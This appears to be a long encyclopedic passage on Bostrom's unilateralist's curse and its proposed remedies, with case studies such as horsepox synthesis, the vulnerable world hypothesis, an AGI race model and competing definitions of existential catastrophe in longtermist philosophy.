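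People also keep disagreeing after sharing their evidence. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs can't disagree if each one's final probability is common knowledge between them. Real people start from different assumptions and can't always tell how carefully someone else has reasoned, so the theorem gives little reason to expect agreement in practice.

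#### Allowing for being the most optimistic

Agents who can't communicate can still correct for the curse by reasoning like a careful bidder at an auction. An agent's decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and then all the others must have found the initiative less attractive. The agent should therefore judge how good the initiative is likely to be if everyone else has decided against it.

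Bostrom and colleagues work this out for agents who act only when their estimates exceed a threshold *T*. Before seeing any evidence, the agents think that the value of the initiative follows a standard normal distribution, so that it is as likely to be good as bad. The best threshold is the value of *T* that maximises

∫ *V* *f*(*V*) [1 − *F*(*T* − *V*)^*N*] d*V*,

where *f*(*V*) is the prior probability density of each possible value *V*, and the expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one agent acts. For a single agent the best threshold is zero. It rises to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

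In this model, half of any estimate is likely to be error, so an agent who estimates an action's value at exactly 1 should, on that evidence alone, expect a true value of about 0.5. If there are four agents, this agent's choice matters only if the other three estimates are all below 1. Accounting for this lowers the expected value to about zero, so the agent should be indifferent between acting and holding back.

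When *V*\* is −1, an agent with a threshold of 1 acts only if the error is greater than 2, which happens about 2.3 per cent of the time. This threshold lowers the chance that at least one of four agents acts from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, which is below the 16 per cent risk for a single agent with no threshold. However, it also makes the group miss some good initiatives. When *V*\* is +1, the chance that someone acts falls from almost 100 per cent to about 94 per cent.

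The working paper also gives a more general formula for this correction, but as printed it has no effect. It accounts for the agent having the highest estimate, but not for what that estimate is. Whatever the initiative's true value, each of the *N* agents has the same 1 in *N* chance of having the highest estimate, so the agent learns nothing about the initiative from this fact alone. The equation for the thresholds doesn't have this problem.

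The reasoning becomes circular when each agent receives only a yes-or-no signal. Suppose each scientist in a group of three sees a green light if publishing a risky paper seems good and a red light if it seems bad, and each light is right 75 per cent of the time. A scientist who sees green might reason that if nobody else is publishing, the other two must have seen red. One green light and two red ones leave only a 25 per cent chance that publishing is good, so the scientist stays silent. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever they see, so the scientist can infer nothing from the others' silence and should trust the green light after all.

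*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the LessWrong forum, shows how to escape this circle, using a method that Feddersen and Pesendorfer published in 1998. Each scientist who sees green should publish with a certain probability, which falls as the group grows. For fifteen scientists it is about 15 per cent. The group then publishes a harmful paper about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone who sees green publishes. It also fails to publish a good paper about 18 per cent of the time. Rational agents therefore avoid the near-certain mistake, but they still do much worse than they would by majority vote, which would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time for the same fifteen scientists.

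Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could follow this kind of reasoning. An agent has to estimate how many others could act, how reliable they are and whether they are making the same correction. The values at stake are seldom easy to measure on a single scale. The forum post offers more hope, citing research that found impressively rational bidding by firms in US government auctions, though Holt and Sherman's participants did much worse. Firms that bid often can learn from losing money, but a government deciding whether to cool the planet would have no such practice.

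#### Deferring in action

Agents can also keep their own opinions but let someone else decide what to do. Bostrom and his co-authors sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Their simplest example, which nobody is likely to adopt, is a rule that only the tallest person able to undertake an initiative may do so, and must judge it on its merits. Although height has nothing to do with good judgement, the rule works because it reduces the number of decision-makers to one. This removes the group's bias but doesn't correct the tallest person's own errors and prejudices.

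Existing institutions are a more realistic choice. People can defer to a law or custom when the curse would disappear if everyone did so. Some people thought two studies might help makers of biological weapons, including the mousepox experiment that worried Bostrom in 2002. A group of scientific journals later agreed to screen papers for dangerous information. The agreement had no legal force, but it made publication depend less on a single editor's judgement. National laws don't help much when any of several countries could act, because the country that likes the initiative most is also the most likely to permit it.

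Where no suitable institution exists, the agents can create one. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Any laboratory with the right skills could have carried on alone, so the case is good evidence that a professional community can restrain itself, though it doesn't show that rival governments would do the same.

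The microbiologists worked by consensus, but a group could also hold a majority vote and ask everyone to respect the result. Voting limits the influence of extreme estimates, because the outcome depends on the median one. It also reduces the effect of individual biases, unless everyone shares them.

If the agents can't communicate, each can imagine how a vote would go and act only if a majority would approve. This works well when people can predict what others think. Those who assume that others agree with them will still act too often, but anyone who realises they are unusually optimistic will hold back.

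### How well the remedies work

Bostrom and colleagues plotted the expected payoff of these strategies for five agents. The table applies their assumptions to a harmful initiative with a value of −1 and a good one with a value of +1. The last column averages over all the initiatives the agents might face, and agents who always knew the true value would score 100.

| Strategy | Harmful initiative goes ahead (per cent) | Good initiative goes ahead (per cent) | Average payoff (per cent of maximum) |
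|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58 | Over 99 | 53 |
| Tallest decides | 16 | 84 | 71 |
| Best threshold, about 1.13 | 8 | 95 | 83 |
| Majority vote | 3 | 97 | 88 |
| Pooled estimates | 1 | 99 | 91 |

Five agents who each act on their own estimate do worse on average than one of them deciding alone. The other four have useful information, but the group wastes it because the most optimistic member alone determines whether the group acts. Even an arbitrary rule such as "tallest decides" is an improvement. Bostrom and colleagues say that this rule nearly matches the threshold method, which is generous, since the arbitrary rule lets through twice as many harmful initiatives of this size and blocks more than three times as many good ones.

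Majority voting does almost as well as pooling all the estimates, even though each voter gives only a yes or no. It is much easier to organise than a full exchange of evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to calculate a threshold. These results assume independent errors and equally competent agents. Voting can still work when neither assumption holds exactly, but it can't correct a mistake that most voters share.

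"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that the best rule will be a mixture of methods that depends on which institutions exist and how easily the agents can communicate. People with different moral theories could accept such a rule. Some might treat it as a moral principle in its own right, and others as a practical way to serve the common good more reliably.

Choosing who gets a vote is harder. The simplest rule is to include everyone who could carry out the initiative, but this may bias the result. Countries that thought geoengineering was a bad idea may never have developed the technology, so a vote among those that did would leave out many of its opponents. A decision made by three governments might also affect millions of people who had no say in it. Outsiders could be included, but they may lack essential information. In the HIV case, nobody could brief them without releasing the secret.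 The working paper suggests that the scientists could instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew it.

A country might also want to vote while planning to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and his co-authors see a case for excluding it, because it would not be giving up any of its freedom to act, as the other voters are. Excluding such countries would also encourage others to accept the outcome. The choice of voters matters just as much for whistleblowers such as Daniel Ellsberg, whose colleagues would probably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers.

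## The curse in use and the objections to conformity

Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers to the press in 1971. They revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Many other people had the clearance to read them, and most presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had followed the principle of conformity by imagining a vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

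Bostrom and colleagues admit, as an objection to their own principle, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks and dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, points out that they went further in the 2013 working paper, where they conceded that the principle might seem to require Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun.

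Bostrom and his co-authors reply that the historical record may be misleading. People may remember unilateral action mainly when it went well, perhaps because the successes were rarer than the failures but more extreme. But extreme successes can outweigh more frequent failures. If one success does 100 units of good and ten failures each do 5 units of harm, acting alone has done good on balance. So the reply works only if people also underestimate the total harm from the failures, and historians could show that only by counting the failures as carefully as the successes.

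They also suggest widening the imagined vote, since many outsiders might have wanted Ellsberg to publish. There is a good reason to do so in his case because, as a commenter on the forum essay notes, many of the people who could have leaked the papers were involved in the conduct that the papers exposed. But this makes the rule easy to bend, since a scientist who wants to publish a dangerous result can also imagine a sympathetic public. To prevent this, agents would have to decide who gets a vote before guessing the result, and Bostrom and colleagues leave open how.

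In their best reply, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg accept that unilateral action may have been good for humanity overall. Scholars in past centuries were probably far too deferential to authority, so a bias towards acting alone may have brought them closer to the right balance. Since the Enlightenment, science has rewarded originality and being first, and deference has weakened. The curse could therefore do more harm in science now than ever before.

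*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, a blog post, suggests that the human instinct to conform may already be an unconscious correction for the curse. If so, anyone who adds a deliberate correction will overshoot. This idea is coherent, but it makes the principle of conformity harder to apply, because people need to know how much they are already holding back.

The five-agent model shows how damaging that could be. The best threshold for acting is about 1.13. Suppose timidity already makes each agent underrate every initiative by that amount, so the group acts at about the best rate without any principle. If all five then raise their thresholds to 1.13 as well, the chance that a harmful initiative with a value of −1 goes ahead falls from 8 to 0.3 per cent, but the chance that a good one with a value of +1 goes ahead falls from 95 to 42 per cent.

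### Where institutions already do the work

Armstrong accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. He imagines a researcher who uses a computer to find a molecule that might treat malaria. The same program flags possible side effects, and many rivals are doing similar searches. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on to the later stages of drug development anyway, because those stages exist largely to catch such problems. Strictly speaking, this isn't a unilateralist situation, since passing the molecule on doesn't give it to any patients.

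Entrepreneurs are a closer match. Most people think a typical new venture is worthless, and they are usually right, but society gains when many people try. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post, explains that acting alone can do good on balance if the harm is small and easy to reverse, or if the person who acts bears the losses while everyone shares the benefits.

Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where society has no such protection. One example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous to study them. When challenged, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, which are ways of managing ordinary research. Nobody has much data on very rare disasters, so estimates depend heavily on each person's model and differ widely, which gives the most optimistic person a large error.

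Armstrong also points to areas with weak regulation, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s, and to new technologies that nobody has regulated yet. A large technology company has more reason to worry about the curse than a small one, because it can reach so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw a popular but harmful product. In 2016, he thought that future artificial intelligence would combine all these problems.

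The "mostly good" essay is much less sympathetic to conformity. It lists many forces that already stop people from acting alone, including loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost funding and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. A general principle of conformity would add to them. According to the essay, people in fields like weapons technology already understand the dangers, and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. Anyone who wants to stop a project should therefore argue about its specific harms.

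The essay's heroes support a narrower conclusion, that dissent and small experiments should be tolerated. They are poor evidence for letting individuals take irreversible risks with everyone's lives. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman defied people who did not share their aims, so the principle never applied to them. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, is a better example because his colleagues did want their patients to live. But a hospital could try handwashing on one ward and stop if it failed. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. The stakes were enormous, but the decision he made alone was to hold back.

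One commenter replied that unilateral action is good "until it suddenly isn't", because modern inventions can do lasting damage worldwide. Another answered that people in every age could have said the same.

### When people share their errors or want different things

Conformity treats other people's reluctance as evidence, so it matters how they came to be reluctant. A commenter on the same essay imagines that 90 per cent of a population takes its opinion on some topic from one guru, while the other 10 per cent follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong. By head count, the minority is acting unilaterally. But suppose there are 100 people, the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and the guru and each of the ten dissenters independently have a 75 per cent chance of being right. The odds are then almost 20,000 to 1 in favour of the dissenters, because the 90 followers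 add no evidence beyond the guru's opinion.

Shared errors therefore weaken both the curse and the remedy for it. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom's slogan about complying in action and defying in thought. This advice at least keeps people's judgements independent enough to be worth combining.

Conformity is also harder to justify when people have different aims. If a government refuses to cool the planet because its own farmers would suffer, its refusal is little evidence about whether the world would benefit, so it gives others no reason to become less confident. Differing aims explain many of the famous cases of dissent, but they also give every would-be unilateralist an excuse to ignore disagreement. In real disputes, people disagree about facts and values at once, and they can easily decide that their opponents have bad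 motives.

Even when people share the same aims, a vote among those able to act solves only part of the problem. For example, a vote among virologists can correct for one laboratory's overconfidence, but it doesn't give them the right to accept a risk for everyone else.

Requiring two agents to act together partly remedies the curse without a vote. The post on digital minds gives the example of ten organisations that each have a 90 per cent chance of judging a difficult plan correctly. A harmful plan has a 65 per cent chance of going ahead if any one of them can start it alone, but a 26 per cent chance if two must independently agree to it.

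### Experiments on unilateral decisions

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in eight main experiments with 1,518 participants and three further studies with 847. They gave hypothetical scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and had members of the public play games for money. In each case, any member of the group could impose a risky event on everyone, and all members had the same goal but different information.

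Participants often imposed the event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, so they acted too often, as the theory predicts. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back when acting looked worthwhile, but the bias towards action usually outweighed this reluctance. The bias was weaker when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

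Baldava's July 2025 computer simulation, *Unilateralist*, recreates one of the games. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member chooses B, in which case everyone gets whatever is in B. Each player receives a private clue with a stated 51 to 100 per cent chance of being right, and decides how strong a clue must be before they will choose B.

Baldava's formulas, which approximate the experimental data, show that people adjust too little for group size. In a group of three, the best rule is to act on clues that are at least 75 per cent reliable. Participants typically required about 76 per cent when the prize was one cent and 80 per cent when it was a dollar, so they were close to the best rule or slightly too cautious. For a group of 50, the best threshold rises to 97 per cent, but the formulas give only 77 per cent for the smaller prize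 and 81 per cent for the larger.

If all 50 players used a threshold of 77 per cent, someone would wrongly choose B about 94 per cent of the time when the prize was in A. With a threshold of 97 per cent, that would fall to about 6 per cent, and the group would still find a prize in B 98 per cent of the time. People evidently notice the stakes but hardly adjust for the number of others who could act.

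These experiments are good evidence that the mistake comes naturally, even to professionals. Because they used scenarios and small prizes, they can't measure how often real laboratories or governments make it. As Armstrong points out, decision-makers there have colleagues, lawyers and regulators, but their careers and reputations may also depend on going ahead.

### Horsepox and dangerous information

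The best-known application of the curse is to the horsepox virus, an extinct relative of smallpox. The virologist David Evans and his colleagues recreated it, partly to develop a smallpox vaccine. Horsepox doesn't cause disease in people, but critics feared that the work would make smallpox easier to recreate. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans described the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016. Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018.

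Gregory Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was a case of the curse. He imagined 100 scientists who all ought to leave a piece of research alone. If each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly pursuing it, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. Publication adds another opportunity for error, because authors can keep submitting a paper until a journal accepts it. The two journals that rejected the horsepox paper may have had other reasons for doing so, but it was still published.

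It is less clear whether Evans was wrong. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attackers. The case therefore shows how one team can settle a question on which informed people disagree, but not that the most optimistic team was mistaken.

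Horsepox is also an example of an information hazard, Bostrom's term for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The curse applies especially well to such hazards because one person can release the information and nobody can take it back. Bostrom and colleagues mention journalists who learn the name of a murder suspect before any charge, or that a celebrity's death was a suicide. The more journalists who know, the more likely it is that one will publish. With gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, one person could release an altered organism or publish the method, which would let others do so.

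### Effective altruists and AI developers

Effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, have turned the curse into practical advice. The EA Forum wiki recommends that groups adopt a decision-making procedure, talk before anyone acts, or habitually defer to other members. A commenter on the "mostly good" essay thinks the curse applies especially well to this movement, because its members joined with similar ideas of the common good. They have also often read the same books and followed the same debates. Consulting another effective altruist may therefore add less independent evidence than consulting a well-informed outsider.

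According to the essay, people bring up the curse mainly when they want to stop somebody else. This is a fair warning, since someone can invoke the curse against almost any new project without saying what is wrong with it. A useful objection would identify who else could have acted and explain why they chose not to.

The post on digital minds applies the advice to people who campaign on behalf of AI systems that might have morally significant experiences. A political campaign that one organisation starts too early could provoke a lasting backlash. If each of the ten organisations in the example has a 10 per cent chance of making such a mistake, there is only a 35 per cent chance that all of them avoid it. If they cut their error rates to 3 per cent by checking their own and each other's reasoning, that chance would rise to 74 per cent. The post also notes that unreliable organisations are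 more likely to act on a bad idea and then to carry it out badly, so the damage may be worse than the basic model implies.

Bargaining can help too. If one organisation wants to start a popular movement and another wants to lobby Congress, each may think the other's plan would ruin its own. If both prefer patient research to having the two campaigns at once, they can agree to wait. Such a bargain is harder to strike when each side expects to gain a great deal by moving first.

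Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models that situation as a race between two developers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. The winner takes the whole prize, *V*, and pays a cost, *I*. If the winner's system proves unsafe, both sides suffer a loss, *D*. Each developer thinks its own system would be safe with probability *s* and its rival's with probability *r*. The advantage of deploying first over letting the rival do so is

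*sV* − *I* + *D*(*s* − *r*).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose *V* is 10, *I* is 9 and *D* is 100. A developer that thinks both systems have an 80 per cent chance of being safe has an advantage of −1, and so no reason to race. If it thinks the rival's chance is only 70 per cent, the advantage becomes 9. It then deploys even though it expects to lose 21, because it expects to lose 30 if the rival goes first. The premium grows with the size of the possible catastrophe, so the developers most afraid of disaster have the strongest reason to race.

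Tan presents this result as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but it describes a different problem. In Bostrom's model, everyone wants the same thing, and it makes no difference who acts. Tan's developers want a private prize and believe it matters greatly who wins. One of them might really be safer and still have reason to race. The two problems overlap when each developer thinks it is the safer one, since at least one must be wrong. Sharing evidence could correct that error, but the developers would still want the prize.

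Tan therefore proposes changing the payoffs, either by requiring developers to deposit a large sum that they would forfeit if they deployed a system without independent safety certification, or by having them share the prize. The analysis assumes that the rival will go ahead if the first developer waits. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first, though the model describes the choice before a race begins.

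### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Better judgement won't stop someone who wants to cause a disaster. Bostrom took up this harder case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Expanding on an image from his 2013 paper, he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or various shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back once it has been drawn, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one so far by luck.

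Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large industrial effort. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to release the same energy, such as heating sand in a microwave oven. Millions of people would then have been able to destroy a city, and cities would have been destroyed even if only a few of those people had wanted to do it.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall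 of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability. The last column of the table considers how much the principle of conformity would help with each.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Effect of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Almost none, since attackers will ignore it |
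| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking before a rival does | Little, unless the states trust each other |
| Worse global warming | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster | Little, since each has an incentive to continue |
| Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger that its inventors don't suspect | Some, if at least a few experts notice the danger |

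Strangelets are a hypothetical form of matter that, in some speculative scenarios, could convert the whole Earth into the same matter. The American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 is a less exotic example of a hidden danger. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers expected because they had misunderstood how one of its ingredients would behave. A vote among the designers wouldn't have helped, since they shared the mistake.

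Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, greatly improving preventive policing and establishing effective global governance. He thinks a general halt to technology is unrealistic, though slowing the most dangerous parts might help. Changing motives would have to work almost perfectly. If ten million people could use a black-ball technology and one in a million would do so, an attack would be virtually certain. Removing 90 per cent of the potential attackers would still leave a 63 per cent chance of at least one attack, and removing 99 per cent would leave about a 10 per cent chance.

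That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom describes an extreme version of policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers continuously analyse the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He presents this as the kind of capability that might be needed to survive if a weapon of mass destruction became easy to make. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he acknowledges that it could support a tyranny. Global governance would deal with states that have reasons to attack first or to keep doing collective damage.

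The most serious objection is that these remedies could cause an existential catastrophe while preventing something less bad. Civilisation might recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, but a worldwide tyranny with total surveillance might never end. Suppose a black ball is certain to appear and has a 10 per cent chance of causing permanent ruin. If a global surveillance regime removed that danger but had a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would double existential risk. Humanity should then reject the regime under maxipok. Bostrom's case for such powers therefore depends on an estimate of how often they would be abused, which he has no reliable way to make.

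The urn is also misleading in one respect, because a ball's colour can depend on which balls humanity has already drawn. A new virus is much less dangerous to a society that already has fast vaccines and good air filters. Faster progress in defence could therefore make the world safer without universal surveillance. Bostrom relies on this when he proposes developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, though he doubts that a defence will always be available in time.

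The hypothesis is also hard to test. It doesn't specify when a black ball should appear, and the absence of one so far is weak evidence about technologies that nobody has invented. Bostrom claims only that we can't reasonably be confident the hypothesis is false. That justifies looking for dangerous technologies and planning for them, but it hardly justifies putting a camera on everyone.

### Is conformity consistent with pre-emptive force?

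In 2002 Bostrom accepted that a state or coalition could justifiably use force, as a last resort, to stop another country from developing a technology that could destroy humanity. Such an attack is itself a unilateral act that spoils someone else's initiative, so the principle of conformity applies to the attacker as well as to the country under attack.

The two positions are compatible. Conformity raises the threshold for acting alone without forbidding it, and in Bostrom's hypothetical case the evidence of disaster is so strong that it would meet almost any threshold. Real intelligence about such threats is seldom that good. If one state thinks a foreign laboratory threatens the world and two equally reliable states don't, the chance of a real threat is only 25 per cent, using the numbers from the example of the three scientists and their coloured lights.

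Whether the alarmed state should still attack depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If stopping a real threat is worth 100 and a needless attack does 1 unit of harm, attacking has an expected value of about 24, even after the state fully allows for the others' doubts. If a needless attack would start a nuclear war and do 100 units of harm, the expected value is −50. Conformity therefore does little to restrain a government that thinks the world is at stake and the war will be small, and governments have often underestimated how large a war will be.

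Consulting other states before an attack fits both positions better than acting alone. Requiring the approval of the United Nations Security Council would make intervention too difficult, since any permanent member could veto it. Approval by a majority of the states able to intervene would be a more natural test, provided they could examine the evidence without revealing the dangerous technology or warning the laboratory. If there were no time for that, a state following the principle would have to ask why the others, with their own intelligence services and just as much to lose, had not already attacked.

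## How longtermists adopted and redefined existential risk

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *Against Longtermism* (2022), a blog post written as a critical response to Ord's book *The Precipice*, points out that "long-term" here means millions of years or more. The view owes much to Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003. Bostrom had addressed his astronomical waste argument mainly to utilitarians, but the philosophers who built on it wanted to persuade other people too.

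### Doing without total utilitarianism

Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), was an early and influential defence of longtermism, written before the word came into use. It argues that humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years, so the expected value of its future is astronomically great. It also argues that some things we could do now would improve that future by a fraction that isn't ridiculously small, and that one millionth would be enough. Beckstead concludes that what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for the general course of our descendants' development.

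Beckstead uses Bostrom's definition of existential risk. He thinks reducing this risk may be the most promising way to influence the distant future, since it requires little knowledge of how people will live then, and markets, governments and charities have little incentive to do it. However, he thinks other lasting changes may matter as much, so he doesn't reduce the task of influencing the distant future to maxipok.

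He also replaces total utilitarianism with four weaker assumptions: that how well history goes depends on how well each period goes, that adding a good period makes history better, that it doesn't matter when a period occurs, and that a risky prospect is worth its expected value. These assumptions leave open how to value a single period. Someone could hold that once a century has ten billion flourishing people, extra people add nothing to its value. This view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion within any one century, but a million such centuries would still be a million times as good as one.

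The problem comes back when we compare histories of different lengths. If an excellent century is worth 100 and a barely good one is worth 1, then 10,001 barely good centuries are better than 100 excellent ones. Beckstead's assumptions are easier to accept than total utilitarianism, but they don't avoid all of its unwelcome results. He says only that his conclusion could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

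Ord came to the subject from work on global health and poverty. *The Precipice* keeps Bostrom's central claim that an existential catastrophe would be uniquely bad because it would destroy the whole future, but supports it with five arguments. A catastrophe could kill everyone alive. It could prevent trillions of good lives. We may owe it to past generations to pass on what they built. A prudent civilisation, like a prudent person, would protect its long-term interests. And if there is no other intelligent life, our loss would matter to the universe as a whole. Bostrom had mentioned some of these ideas in 2013, after a long discussion of how many lives were at stake. Ord makes them much more prominent, and his estimate of a one-in-six risk this century makes the danger to people alive today a strong argument by itself.

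Moral theories may agree less than this list suggests. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating miserable lives is bad but creating happy ones isn't good. Suppose the future holds a trillion happy lives and a billion miserable ones. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may count only the billion, and so prefer a peaceful extinction, but would be horrified by a permanent dystopia. Ord replies that we can't be certain the asymmetry is correct, and that survival keeps our options open. The reviewer answers that survival could also trap humanity in a terrible future. So preventing permanent dystopia has broader support than preventing extinction, and anyone arguing for reducing existential risk in general has to specify which kind they mean.

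The Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make the strongest claim. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they argue that the effect on the far future, which might begin 100 years from now, is the most important feature of our actions today. Their precise version covers only the most important decisions, such as how a society should spend its money or which career someone should choose. In those decisions, they argue, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

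To test this, they estimate how much good money can do in the near future. Bednets that protect people from malaria save about one life for every $4,000, so $1 billion would save 250,000 lives. One of their more cautious scenarios, in which humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, contains 10¹⁴ future lives. In that scenario, spending the $1 billion on safety would save more lives in expectation than spending it on bednets if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one in 400 million.

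Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge Bostrom's 2003 article and Beckstead's dissertation as precedents, but say their argument needs fewer assumptions than either. They calculate with total utilitarianism but call it inessential, arguing that the conclusion survives if we are averse to risk, give priority to the worst off or hold various other views about population. They also argue that it extends to what we ought to do on any plausible non-consequentialist theory. They admit that the argument may need an assumption about very small probabilities of enormous benefits. Dropping utilitarianism doesn't remove this assumption, which many critics distrust most and which Bostrom's case for putting safety above present aid also depended on.

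The claim is also narrower than its name suggests. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case concerns small sets of risks and choices.

### One collapse under several definitions

As the idea spread, philosophers disagreed about what counts as an existential catastrophe. To see how their views differ, suppose a nuclear war destroys civilisation everywhere. The survivors have a 10 per cent chance of ever rebuilding it, and after 2,000 years they succeed. Let a future with civilisation be worth 100 and a future without it be worth nothing, and suppose civilisation would certainly have lasted without the war. The war lowers the expected value of the future from 100 to 10, and the recovery raises it back to 100.

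Bostrom's 2013 definition of an existential catastrophe required either premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential. The survivors did recover, so the destruction wasn't permanent and the war wasn't an existential catastrophe. This fits the paper's definition of an "unrecovered collapse" as one in which the lost capabilities never return. But people living in the ruins couldn't have known whether their collapse would be permanent, so they could only have said that it was 90 per cent likely to be an existential catastrophe.

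Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, raised this problem with the example of a worldwide tyranny that offers only a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that such a regime is an existential catastrophe, but odd to call it one if humanity later escapes. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the war is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, because it destroys 90 per cent of expected value. The recovery is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value. They borrowed the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

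Under this definition, humanity can suffer more than one existential catastrophe. If the survivors of the first had lost their last chance of rebuilding, that would have been a second. This is coherent, but it weakens Bostrom's point that humanity would get no second try.

By 2020 Ord had returned to the language of potential. *The Precipice* defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and lists unrecoverable collapse as one way this could happen. "Unrecoverable" differs slightly from Bostrom's "unrecovered", because a collapse with a 10 per cent chance of recovery is recoverable in the ordinary sense, even if no recovery ever happens. But Ord also includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery", in a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis.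 Ord says he leaves the thresholds vague, so it is unclear whether 10 per cent counts as remote.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several kinds of definition. One that mentions only extinction excludes the war, along with permanent tyranny. One based on the value humanity actually loses gives the same verdict as Bostrom's, but has strange results elsewhere. Suppose you help someone across the road, which changes who meets whom and, a century later, leads by pure chance to the birth of a permanent dictator. Your good deed would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this may be harmless, since nobody could have predicted it, but leans towards a definition based on expected value. Slightly simplified, it counts an event as an existential catastrophe if

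*E* − *E*<sub>C</sub> > *α*(*E* − *E*<sub>X</sub>).

Here *E* is the expected value of the future before the event, *E*<sub>C</sub> is what it would be if the event occurred, and *E*<sub>X</sub> is what it would be if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. The fraction *α* sets how large the loss has to be. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. In the war, *E* is 100, *E*<sub>C</sub> is 10 and *E*<sub>X</sub> is 0, so the loss is 90. That passes the 50 per cent test but just fails the 90 per cent test, which requires a loss greater than 90. If life without civilisation is worth 5 instead of nothing, *E*<sub>C</sub> rises to 14.5 and the war fails the 90 per cent test by a wider margin.

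| Definition | In the ruins | After the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | No | No |
| Bostrom's 2013 wording | 90 per cent likely | No |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Yes | Yes, then a eucatastrophe |
| Ord's 2020 wording | Depends whether 10 per cent is "remote" | Doubtful, since humanity recovered |
| Greaves, losses above 50 per cent | Yes | Yes, judged from before the war |
| Greaves, losses above 90 per cent | Narrowly no | Narrowly no |

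The words "judged from before the war" matter because survivors already know that the war has happened, so it doesn't lower expected value any further when measured from what they know. Greaves calls this the problem of old catastrophes and suggests judging an event by the evidence available before it occurred.

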